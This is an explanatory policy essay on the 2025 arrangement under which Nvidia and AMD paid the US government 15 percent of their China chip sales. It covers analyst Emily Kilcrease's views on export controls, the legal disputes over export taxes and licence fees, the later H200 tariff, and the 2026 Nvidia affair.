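# Emily Kilcrease on Nvidia's H20 Sales to China and the 15 Percent Payment to the US Government

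## The 2025 reversal and Kilcrease's place in the debate

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, sell certain artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had designed for China to comply with earlier US limits. The administration had halted sales of both chips four months before on national security grounds. The reversal and the payment started an argument among lawyers, former officials and policy analysts about what the United States wants from its controls on chip exports.

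Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, is one of the analysts whose work bears on that argument. She gave her broadest recent judgement in a November 2026 Foreign Affairs article written with Vivek Chilukuri, a colleague at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Real Nvidia Scandal* (2026), they call US export-control policy "riddled with loopholes, hobbled by incapacity and infighting, and divorced from clear strategy". They warn that the country could lose its lead in AI unless Washington repairs the policy.

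Kilcrease has made no readily traceable public remark on the 15 percent payment itself, so her view of it must be inferred, with some caution, from what she has written and said about the export controls as a whole.

### Kilcrease's career and her record on chip controls

Kilcrease directs the Energy, Economics and Security Program at CNAS. According to her CNAS profile, *Emily Kilcrease*, she began her government career at the Department of the Interior, working on trade and environment policy. She then oversaw the Commerce Department's work on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, before serving on the National Security Council as a director for international trade, investment and development. In her last government post, as deputy assistant US trade representative, she led her agency's CFIUS work, coordinated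 its policy on related tools such as export controls, and helped negotiate and enforce the Phase One trade agreement with China. Her main speciality in government was therefore investment screening, though she also worked on export controls. In January 2024 she testified on both subjects to the Senate Banking Committee in a personal capacity, and CNAS (2024) published her statement.

Well before the deal, Kilcrease described the aim of the chip controls to Palmer (2023) for *‘An Act of War’*, a New York Times Magazine article. She said Washington had identified "key tech areas that China should not advance in", and that those areas would also drive future economic growth. She also said the controls had removed a choice between national resilience and commercial motives. She seems to have meant that Chinese companies could no longer weigh the convenience of foreign chips against the security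 of a domestic supply. Renewed H20 sales would restore part of that choice.

Kilcrease's long statement closest in time to the deal is *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease, 2025), an interview that the website War on the Rocks published on 16 July 2025, the same week Nvidia learned it would get its licences. In it she returned to her earlier argument that the United States needed allies for its chip controls to work. She called the alignment with Japan and the Netherlands, which both make chipmaking machines, a political success. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations, a clear national security justification and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by cooperating on Russia. She also called the alignment "a single tactical victory in a broader strategic context", because neither country matched every American measure. One measure they did not match was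 the US ban on its citizens working in advanced Chinese chip plants.

It is reasonable to infer that Washington makes its security argument harder to put to an ally when it takes money for sales it had stopped on security grounds. This is only an inference, because Kilcrease gave the interview before anyone had announced a payment. On 6 August, five days before Trump confirmed the deal, the trade news service Export Compliance Daily (2025) cited her in an article on whether allies would be less willing to reduce their dependence on China if Washington eased its own controls. The article gave the planned H20 sales as an example of such easing.

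Kilcrease discussed why Washington had rolled back some tariffs and technology restrictions on *Washington’s New China Tech Strategy*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. CNAS's podcast, Derisky Business, carried the discussion as a *Bonus* episode (2026) in January. In her April CNAS report, *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), she argues that the United States is using economic pressure in newer ways and on a larger scale than at any time since the Second World War, and needs a doctrine to guide it. The November 2026 articles followed Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's resignation and quick return amid allegations of Chinese influence. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) connected these events to a wider debate over whether Washington does enough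 to keep advanced chips from China. Kilcrease and Chilukuri called them a wake-up call for Congress in a second joint piece, which CNAS also published.

These writings show that Kilcrease thinks chip controls serve a real security purpose and wants them run with more strategy and capacity. They do not establish what she thinks of charging for a licence. Her colleagues commented on the payment at the time. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025), a round-up from 21 August, drew on Geoffrey Gertz, Liza Tobin and Janet Egan, among others. Nothing Kilcrease signed commits her to their views.

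### Export licences and the origin of the H20

An export control is a government restriction on selling certain goods or technology abroad, in this case for national security reasons. It usually requires the exporter to apply for a licence to make the sale rather than banning it outright, and the government may grant the licence, refuse it or leave the application undecided. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls and decides on applications together with other departments, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export, without publishing a general rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. It used such letters for the H20 and the MI308.

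A licence requirement leaves the decision with the government, so officials can go from blocking almost all sales to allowing them freely, or the reverse, without changing the requirement's wording, as they did in 2025.

The H20 was a product of US export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China by requiring a licence for chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia responded with chips that fell below the thresholds and, as Fortune (2024) put it, "still offered the same advanced capabilities". A year later the administration tightened the rules to close that loophole, and Nvidia designed new chips to comply, including the H20.

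China once brought in as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes sales of AI chips. By February 2024 that share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, acknowledged that the government had not granted Nvidia any licences for its restricted products. Nvidia could therefore sell only chips that didn't need a licence in China.

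### From the April restriction to the August deal

That route closed on 15 April 2025, when Nvidia disclosed in a regulatory filing that the government would require a licence for H20 exports to China for the "indefinite future". According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints* (2025), officials worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion accounting charge because it could no longer sell the H20 as planned. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308, and that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7 percent and AMD's 7.6 percent in after-hours trading.

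The final charge, which Nvidia booked at the end of May, was somewhat lower at $4.5 billion (Sternlicht, 2025). Nvidia also expected to lose $10.5 billion in revenue (Sternlicht, 2025), most of it in the second quarter. AMD told investors to expect its sales for the year to be $1.5 billion lower (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Two things then pushed toward allowing H20 sales, and analysts differ in which they stress. The first was a deal with China. The two countries had spent the spring restricting each other's supplies, and in June they agreed to step back. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China agreed to license exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many high-technology products need, and the United States agreed to lift its newest controls and allow licensed exports of the H20. The second was Huang's campaign against the controls. He had long argued that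 they shut American companies out of China and encouraged Chinese rivals, and he met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, wrote that Nvidia had gone from the chief target of US technology controls to their "chief influencer", at least for now.

A few days after that meeting, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would get the licences. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since a president who wanted a deal with China had reason to listen to a chief executive who wanted the same sales. The government promised the licences in July, but the 15 percent payment became public only in August, so the payment looks like a late addition to a decision already made and was probably not the original reason for the reversal.

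Trump gave a different account at a news conference on 11 August. He said Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions and that he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something". He asked for 20 percent and Huang talked him down to 15, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip sales* (2025). Trump also called the H20 "obsolete" and claimed that China already had an equivalent under another name. He confirmed that AMD would pay on the same terms, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

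Few terms of the deal were known. An unnamed US official told Export Compliance Daily that each company would pay 15 percent of its total revenue from exporting the chips to China (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*). That is more than 15 percent of profit would be, because the company owes it before subtracting any costs. The deal did not cover Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, though Trump said he might consider a weakened version for China.

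Some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the press. One BIS official told the same outlet that the licences did not make the payment a condition, though this claim rests on a single anonymous source. A condition written into a licence binds the exporter and BIS can enforce it, whereas a promise made alongside the licence leaves open who collects the money, when it is due, and what happens if a company does not pay. The lack of a written condition also adds to the separate dispute over whether the government may charge for a licence at all.

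At the end of August, Nvidia still described the arrangement as unsettled. It told investors that the government had published no regulation codifying the payment. Capital Brief reported that Nvidia also warned that a demand for such a payment could raise its costs and expose it to litigation.

### What the payment was worth

Forecasts from the time put Nvidia's annual H20 sales in China at about $15 billion and AMD's MI308 sales at about $0.8 billion. If Chinese customers bought the chips as forecast, the government's 15 percent share would be roughly $2.4 billion a year, with $2.25 billion from Nvidia and $0.12 billion from AMD.

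In late August Kress said that some Chinese customers had received licences in the preceding weeks, but that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. She thought Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips in the following quarter if the politics allowed, which would have meant $300 million to $750 million for the government, but she left those sales out of the company's forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's quarterly sales to customers billed in China had already fallen to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. Ma (2025) reported that in October Huang told an audience at the investment firm Citadel that all of Nvidia's forecasts assumed no sales in China, and that any sales there would be "a bonus".

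That caution proved justified. Kress told analysts in November 2025 that H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million. AMD reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China for the last three months of 2025. If the 15 percent applied to all of these sales, the government's share would be about $66 million, less than 3 percent of the forecast sum. These figures cover only one quarter for each company. It is not publicly known how much money, if any, the government received.

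By then attention had moved to the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that the administration approved for China in December 2025 on different terms. H200 sales are subject to a 25 percent import tariff introduced in January 2026, so they add nothing to the 15 percent payment, but they met a similar obstacle. BIS issued licences for limited quantities. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Chinese customs officials then told agents in January that the chips were "not permitted" to enter the country, and the Chinese government told domestic technology companies to halt their orders. In May 2026 Kress was still unsure whether Nvidia would earn anything from the approved sales. Huang said that the company had ceded the Chinese market to Huawei and other local firms, Wccftech reported in *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026).

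## Whether the government may charge for an export licence

Two days after Trump confirmed the deal, Geoffrey Gertz and Liza Tobin discussed whether the 15 percent payment was legal in CNAS's *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025), an episode of *Derisky Business*, the podcast Gertz hosts with Kilcrease, who was on vacation. Gertz wrote on LinkedIn that there was "a very good chance all of this gets struck down in the courts" because it was unclear what legal authority the administration was trying to use, Export Compliance Daily reported. According to the podcast's episode list, Kilcrease later discussed the Supreme Court's hearing on Trump's tariffs, a case that later mattered for the charge on the H200.

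Lawyers have raised two main objections to the payment. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA, the statute that gives BIS its licensing powers, forbids fees on licence applications. Congress could repeal the ban on fees, but it could not authorise an export tax, because the constitutional ban applies to Congress too.

### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Export Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." According to Fortune (2025), some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, including Alexander Hamilton, wanted the new government to be able to tax exports. Southern delegates, whose states depended on crop exports, feared that a northern majority would use such a tax against them, and they secured the ban.

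The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. In United States v. IBM (1996), IBM had insured its export shipments with foreign insurers, and the government had charged a 4 percent excise tax on the premiums, as it did for foreign insurance generally. The government asked the Court to abandon Thames & Mersey, a 1915 ruling that had struck down a similar tax on marine insurance for exports. The Court refused, and held that the clause bars a tax on goods in export transit even if the tax treats exports and other goods alike.

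Two years later, in United States v. United States Shoe, the Court unanimously struck down the Harbor Maintenance Tax as applied to exports. The tax was 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports. Because the money went to harbour upkeep, the government called the tax a user fee, meaning a payment for a service. The Court agreed that exporters can owe genuine user fees, but it found that the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbour, which depends more on factors such as the size of the ship and the time it spends in port.

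The 15 percent payment is much harder to defend as a user fee than the harbour tax was. The harbour tax on $100 million of goods was $125,000, while the payment on the same amount is $15 million. The service would presumably be BIS's review of the licence application, and the cost of that review depends little on the size of the sale. Orders for $10 million and $1 billion of H20s would raise many of the same questions for BIS, yet Nvidia would owe $1.5 million on the first and $150 million on the second. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, concluded that the companies would in effect be paying an export tax, and suggested that nobody called it one partly because such a tax appears to be unconstitutional.

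The Court does allow general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else. It once upheld a tax on corporate net income as applied to a company that mainly exported, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). That exception does not cover the payment, because only two companies owed it, on sales of two chips to one country.

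### ECRA's ban on fees

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an application for an export licence. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the provision left the legal authority for the payment "murky". CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* described the statute as a barrier in addition to the constitutional one.

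The ban's scope depends on the words "in connection with". On a narrow reading, they cover only charges for handling the paperwork, such as a filing fee, and not a share of later sales. On a broad reading, they cover any payment the government demands in return for a licence. The broad reading seems to fit the ban's purpose better, since it would be odd for Congress to forbid a $500 filing fee but permit a $15 million charge for the same licence. However, as of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no court decision interpreting the provision.

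In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Vivian Dong (2026) added an objection about the power to tax. Dong is a former litigator who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. Dong argues that the payment raises general revenue, which only Congress may authorise, and relies on National Cable Television Association v. United States. In that case, the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges that amount to taxes, and read a general fee statute as allowing agencies to charge only the former. If that is right, the administration needs a statute that permits the payment, and showing that no statute forbids it is not enough.

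### Three replies

The Commerce Department and BIS did not answer Export Compliance Daily's questions about the deal, so the arguments that it is legal have come mostly from lawyers predicting how the government might defend it.

Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, but that does not make the payment lawful, because ECRA's ban has no exception for willing applicants. The agreement was also not much like a gift to the Treasury, since the companies needed permission that only the government could give. Trump said he had asked Huang for money "because I'm giving you a release" from the restrictions. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, thought the companies were unlikely to sue because they had agreed to the payment.

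The government could also argue that the payment is a side deal, separate from licensing. The anonymous BIS official's claim that the licences did not mention the payment would support this defence, but the defence did not persuade Kendler. The more the government separates the payment from the licence, the less it can rely on its licensing powers to demand the money, so it would need some other authority to do so.

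The strongest reply is that the H20 may not be an article "exported from any State" at all, because it is made in Taiwan and can go from there to China without entering the United States. Dong acknowledges that some cases limit the clause to goods leaving American soil and that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the point. This seriously weakens the constitutional objection to the August deal but not the statutory one, because ECRA also covers foreign-made goods with enough American content, and its fee ban applies regardless of where the goods were made. The government could hardly require a licence for a chip from Taiwan under ECRA and then claim that ECRA's fee ban does not cover it.

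ECRA therefore probably provides a stronger objection to the August payment than the Export Clause, which drew much of the attention.

### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could put right. Nvidia and AMD would have the simplest claim to standing because they would be the ones paying, but they had little reason to sue. The Congressional Research Service points out that if a court struck down the charge, the government could respond by refusing the licences. For Nvidia, 85 percent of the revenue from a sale is worth more than no sale.

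Huang's later account of the H200 deal suggests the same attitude. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent. Huang said he had proposed 15 percent and accepted when Trump settled on 25. "Of course, we would like it to be lower," he said, but he called the chance to compete in China "a big gift". He added that Nvidia would comply if the government asked for the same share of Blackwell sales.

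Dong argues that many others could sue. Rival chipmakers face new competition in China, cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can now buy chips instead of renting them, American AI developers face better-equipped Chinese competitors, and other buyers of Nvidia chips may wait longer or pay more. All these injuries come from the licences, but the allegedly illegal part is the payment. Dong connects the two by arguing that Trump would not have allowed the licences without the money.

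For the H20, that connection looks weak. In July 2025, about a month before the payment became public, Nvidia said the government had promised it licences. The government could argue that it would have licensed the chips anyway, so a ruling against the payment would not change any competitor's position. The connection is much stronger for the H200, because Trump announced the permission and the 25 percent charge together.

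State governments could avoid this difficulty, because the payment itself could reduce their tax revenue. Most states tax a company on the portion of its net income that matches their share of its sales:

State tax = state rate × company net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

If a $15 million payment lowered Nvidia's taxable income by the same amount, a state that accounted for 10 percent of its sales and taxed income at 8 percent would lose $120,000 in revenue. The sum is small, but the Supreme Court has accepted the loss of specific tax revenues as an injury. Nvidia's Chinese customers could make a similar claim if the company passed the charge on to them, though Dong thinks they are highly unlikely to risk their supply of chips by doing so.

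Even a plaintiff with standing could not rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, because ECRA bars such challenges to BIS's licensing decisions. Dong argues that courts can still intervene when an agency plainly violates a specific and mandatory prohibition, and that the fee ban is one. Plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS's authority did not identify any such prohibition. But the Supreme Court warned in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025) that claims of this type rarely succeed. Constitutional claims are easier to bring because ECRA does not bar them.

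### How the H200 charge works

For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. In mid-January 2026 BIS issued a rule that replaced its presumption against licensing such chips for China with case-by-case review. The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. His proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, public bodies and several other domestic uses.

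Under the August 2025 deal, if a Chinese company orders $100 million of H20s and BIS licenses the sale, the chips travel from Taiwan to China. Nvidia collects the $100 million and owes the US government $15 million.

Under the January 2026 design, the company orders $100 million of H200s. BIS licenses the sale, but the chips must first go from Taiwan to the United States for testing. If US customs officials value the chips at the full sale price, the importer owes $25 million when the chips enter the country. The laboratory then tests them, and Nvidia sends them on to China. The importer would have owed nothing if the same chips had been going to a data centre in Texas. The tariff is also due before the chips reach Chinese customs, whereas the 15 percent was a share of revenue and so depended on a completed sale.

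Kilcrease's colleagues Janet Egan and James Sanders wrote in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the combination "effectively imposes a 25 percent export fee". They thought the testing requirement served a real purpose by confirming that the chips match the licence application, but might also be a way around the constitutional ban.

### Whether the new design is lawful

Unlike the August arrangement, the redesign rested on a statute that allows the government to collect money. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Section 232 permits licence fees on imports. In February 2026, in Learning Resources v. Trump, the Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does.

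Section 232, however, authorises tariffs that adjust imports, and it is doubtful that this one does. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States relied too heavily on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts nearly all the chips that Americans would use. It falls mainly, and perhaps only, on chips that enter the country because BIS requires them to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration could appear to be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". In the tariff's defence, the Service adds that the measure might reach some chips for domestic use, that it might encourage companies to make chips in the United States for export, and that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on such matters, though a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have weakened that deference.

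The ECRA question remains, even though BIS's rule doesn't include the 25 percent and the money now goes through customs under another statute. Dong calls this separation "formal, not functional", because the duty is still the price of using the licence. The Congressional Research Service finds it debatable. Egan and Sanders found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both the rule and the tariff, while BIS may also license some other chips that escape the tariff. A defender can therefore say that the tariff is not a licence fee, but critics can point out that Egan and Sanders assumed in their estimates that the administration would license only the chips on which it collects the 25 percent.

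The redesign may have weakened the government's position under the Export Clause. H200s bound for China now ship from the United States, so the argument about Taiwan no longer works. The government can instead argue that it is taxing an import. Countries routinely charge duty on goods that are later re-exported, and nobody ordinarily calls that an export tax. Dong replies that courts look at how a tax operates in practice, and that this one applies only because the chips are going to China.

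The Congressional Research Service suggests that the tariff may be safer if it also reaches some chips that stay in the United States. That argument seems weak after United States Shoe, in which the Court struck down the harbour tax as applied to exports even though the tax also fell on imports and domestic cargo. The government's better argument is that the export journey has not yet begun when the chips enter the United States. A court would then have to decide whether a stop ordered by BIS interrupts a journey that was always going to end in China.

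Huang's testimony, which came after both legal analyses, supports the critics on the facts. He described payment for permission to ship, at a rate he and Trump had haggled over. A rate set by haggling is hard to present as the cost of a service or as the tariff needed to reduce dependence on foreign chips.

The sums at stake have also grown. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026, and then stopped shipping them. If the tariff applied to the full value of those sales, it came to about $600 million.

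In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service described one lawsuit over the H200 arrangement. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued the company in a Delaware state court that January, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments. They asked only to see company records, so the case would not directly settle any of these questions. Congress could amend ECRA or Section 232 to say whether such charges are allowed, without waiting for a plaintiff to challenge them, but the Export Clause would still limit what it could approve.

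## What a price on licences does to export controls

Critics of the 15 percent payment also argued that charging for licences damages export controls, a policy objection that would remain even if Congress repealed ECRA's ban on fees. They said BIS should decide an application on security risk, based on what the chip can do, who will use it and for what. If approval also brings in money, the government has a reason to approve that is unrelated to risk. Companies learn to offer the president a deal instead of making their case to BIS. China and US allies then conclude that the controls are negotiable, so China bargains over them and allies see less reason to adopt their own.

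Kilcrease has publicly supported only part of this argument. She has said that a clear security justification helped win allies' support, which is the premise of the claim about allies. The claims about revenue and bargaining come from others, including her colleague Geoffrey Gertz and the former officials Peter Harrell and Thea Kendler.

### Security risk and revenue

Gertz argued that if selling H20s to China is a security risk, Washington shouldn't allow it, and if it isn't, there is no reason to penalise the sale. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, likewise told Export Compliance Daily that the government should prohibit dangerous sales rather than make money from them.

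The dilemma is somewhat oversimplified, because risk comes in degrees and governments often tax a harmful activity without banning it. A defender could say that the H20 carried a modest risk, that the benefits of selling it were somewhat larger, and that the 15 percent compensated the public for the risk. But then the charge should depend on the risk, and Trump and Huang simply haggled over it. It is also unclear how money in the Treasury would offset whatever a Chinese military laboratory did with the chips. The rate rose to 25 percent for the more powerful H200, which could reflect a higher risk or just a seller charging more for a better product.

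Harrell objected that the deal "creates perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to issue harmful licences to raise cash. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the China committee, had a similar worry about the precedent. The incentive looks weak for the agencies themselves, because even the forecast $2.4 billion a year would have been less than 0.05 percent of federal revenue, and there is no sign that BIS would have kept any of it. It is more plausible for a president, who can present the money as a personal success and who, in this case, asked for it himself.

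The departments that review licence applications would also find it hard to refuse one after the president had agreed a price with the applicant's chief executive. Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser now at the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, asked how the administration would ensure that licences were still judged "objectively, on the basis of facts and merit".

### Bargaining with the president

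Kendler called the deal a quid pro quo that had no place in national security, and said it suggested a process that might not be fair to all companies. A small manufacturer of lasers or sensors probably can't get a meeting at the White House the way Nvidia's chief executive can. Former officials and industry lawyers also asked whether companies could strike similar deals over the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. Such deals would be more serious than the H20 deal, because BIS lists organisations it considers a particular risk.

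Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) describes the chips as unlikely to transform China's AI prospects. Its greater concern is that the administration could use licences as leverage over private companies. If a government can stop a company's sales with a letter, it can also charge the company to resume them. Events between April and August 2025 followed that pattern, though probably not by design, since officials had promised the licences before the payment became public.

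Huang's testimony about the H200 is the best evidence that companies have learned to bargain. When he said that Nvidia would pay the same share on Blackwell chips, he in effect accepted a price for sales the government had not yet agreed to allow.

### Allies and China

In the July 2025 interview, which revisited her 2023 article *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, Kilcrease listed a clear security justification among the reasons for the United States' alignment with Japan and the Netherlands. She called the alignment "a significant milestone". The three countries had imposed joint controls in peacetime to address a problem specific to China, and they had acted outside the multilateral regimes, the standing groups in which governments coordinate export controls.

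Applying this to the payment is an inference that Kilcrease has not publicly made. A Dutch minister who restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China has to tell the manufacturer that national security justifies the lost sales. That is harder to argue when the US government is taking a share of Nvidia's sales to China and the Netherlands gets none of the money. But Kilcrease credited the alignment to several causes, so weakening one would not necessarily undo it.

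Others made the argument about allies directly, though in reference to the trade deal with China. Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025) quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, who feared that Washington would lose credibility by imposing controls and then withdrawing them in trade negotiations. *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025), from the same publication, quoted Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, who wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make US security controls a negotiable part of trade and had "finally succeeded." He expected allies to wonder why they should restrict their own exports when the United States was prepared to trade its restrictions away.

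Both men spoke in July, before the payment became public, so the damage they feared did not depend on it. The payment also suggested that a company could get a control loosened with money, as another government could with concessions. Krishnamoorthi said it signalled to China and US allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, said Beijing must be gloating.

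These predictions are the least tested part of the argument. Neither Kaushik nor Padilla named an ally that had relaxed its controls or refused an American request because of the H20. The effect would be hard to detect even if it were real, since a government that hesitates over a new control rarely gives all its reasons in public. Kilcrease still gives allies a large role. *A Sectoral Agreement on Semiconductors*, a proposal she wrote with Gertz and listed by CNAS, aims to reinforce US and allied leadership in the industry.

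### The administration's case

The administration defended the H20's release on three grounds: the chip was old, its release was part of a trade bargain, and the public should share in the gain.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip" and said the United States still did not sell its best semiconductors to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would approve the sales if Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent, and suggested that they did. He also said the H20 had been "a negotiating chip" in that spring's talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar account in Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025). Trump defended the payment itself by saying that if he gave Nvidia a release, the country should get something in return. According to AIwire (2025), other supporters saw the arrangement as leverage that kept the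 most advanced chips out of China while letting Washington track the shipments.

The trade argument is the most substantial of these. American manufacturers needed Chinese rare earths, and lifting the export control on a middling chip to get them could have left the country more secure overall. But the United States had historically kept security controls out of trade talks, particularly with China. Trading one away gives China a reason to restrict another material the next time it wants a control lifted.

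The three grounds also fit together poorly. If Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, the H20 was worth little as a concession. In June, Bessent had also described the H20 to Congress as "very upper-end" and denied that the agreement with China was a quid pro quo. Kaushik disputed the claim that the chip's age made it harmless. He said that 2,700 H20s were enough for supercomputer performance, and in April officials had cited use in a supercomputer as the danger. To follow the shipments, BIS can require reports as a condition of a licence without charging for the licence. And if China had already given something for the H20's release, the government was charging Nvidia for a decision it had already traded to China.

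### Whether the deal set a precedent

In August 2025 Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and suggested it could spread to other industries. CSIS noted that officials had discussed extending it to other items. CSIS considered the ethical problem larger than the legal one, because the deal signalled that US national security was "up for sale".

The government repeated the charge within four months. On 8 December, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China with a 25 percent charge, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). By late February, Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

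The critics were therefore right that the H20 deal would not be a one-off. The second charge was higher and covered a better chip. The evidence for Bessent's forecast about other industries is much weaker, because the documented repeat involved the same industry and company. The administration also discussed taking a stake in the chipmaker Intel that August, which showed a similar interest in public returns from private companies but was not a charge for an export licence.

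The repeat does not prove that money drove the decisions. The administration also tightened some controls in the same period. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, described this as ending a way for them to buy Nvidia chips abroad. Blackwell sales to China were still hypothetical when Huang testified, and a government that wanted only revenue would probably have licensed Blackwell as well. But tightening the rules on purchases abroad probably cost the Treasury little, since those chips would not normally have passed through the United States and incurred the duty.

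Events so far support a limited version of the precedent argument. A payment has become a normal part of deals over AI chips for China, but it has not made every chip available.

### Kilcrease on the Nvidia affair

After Huang's reinstatement in November 2026, Kilcrease discussed the affair on Bloomberg's *The Close*. According to a CNAS summary, she argued that the allegations of possible chip diversion and Chinese influence were serious and needed a thorough investigation. Diversion means that chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with someone who could not legally have bought them.

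In her two articles with Chilukuri that month, she treated the affair as a sign of wider faults in export-control policy: loopholes, incapacity, infighting and a lack of strategy. This criticism is separate from the precedent argument, since Washington could fix these faults without ending the charge for licences, and vice versa. The two criticisms overlap on strategy, because it is hard to say what a control is for when officials describe it as a defence against Chinese supercomputers in April and a bargaining tool in July.

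Other analysts reached similar conclusions. In an American Enterprise Institute article, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Feith (2026) had told the Senate Banking Committee in June, before the affair, that reports of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

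The case against Nvidia itself is less clear. McKenzie (2026), in *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations*, reported that congressional committees would question the company's executives about chip exports and possible security breaches. Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Congress has reason to act on the smuggling whether or not Nvidia did anything wrong.

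### Rules and bills that address these faults

Several measures address the faults that Kilcrease and Chilukuri named, although that does not mean that either of them has endorsed each one.

The most important new rule concerns remote access. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced Nvidia chip can rent time over the internet on one in, say, a Singapore data centre. The chip never enters China, so restricting shipments to China does not prevent this. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access as a path of least resistance for buyers who wanted to avoid the controls.

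BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). McQue (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026) connected the rule to suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold such access. Dille (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026) called it the first policy response to the Nvidia affair. But the law firm Wiley Rein (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026) described it as "long-awaited", so the affair may have affected the timing more than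 the content.

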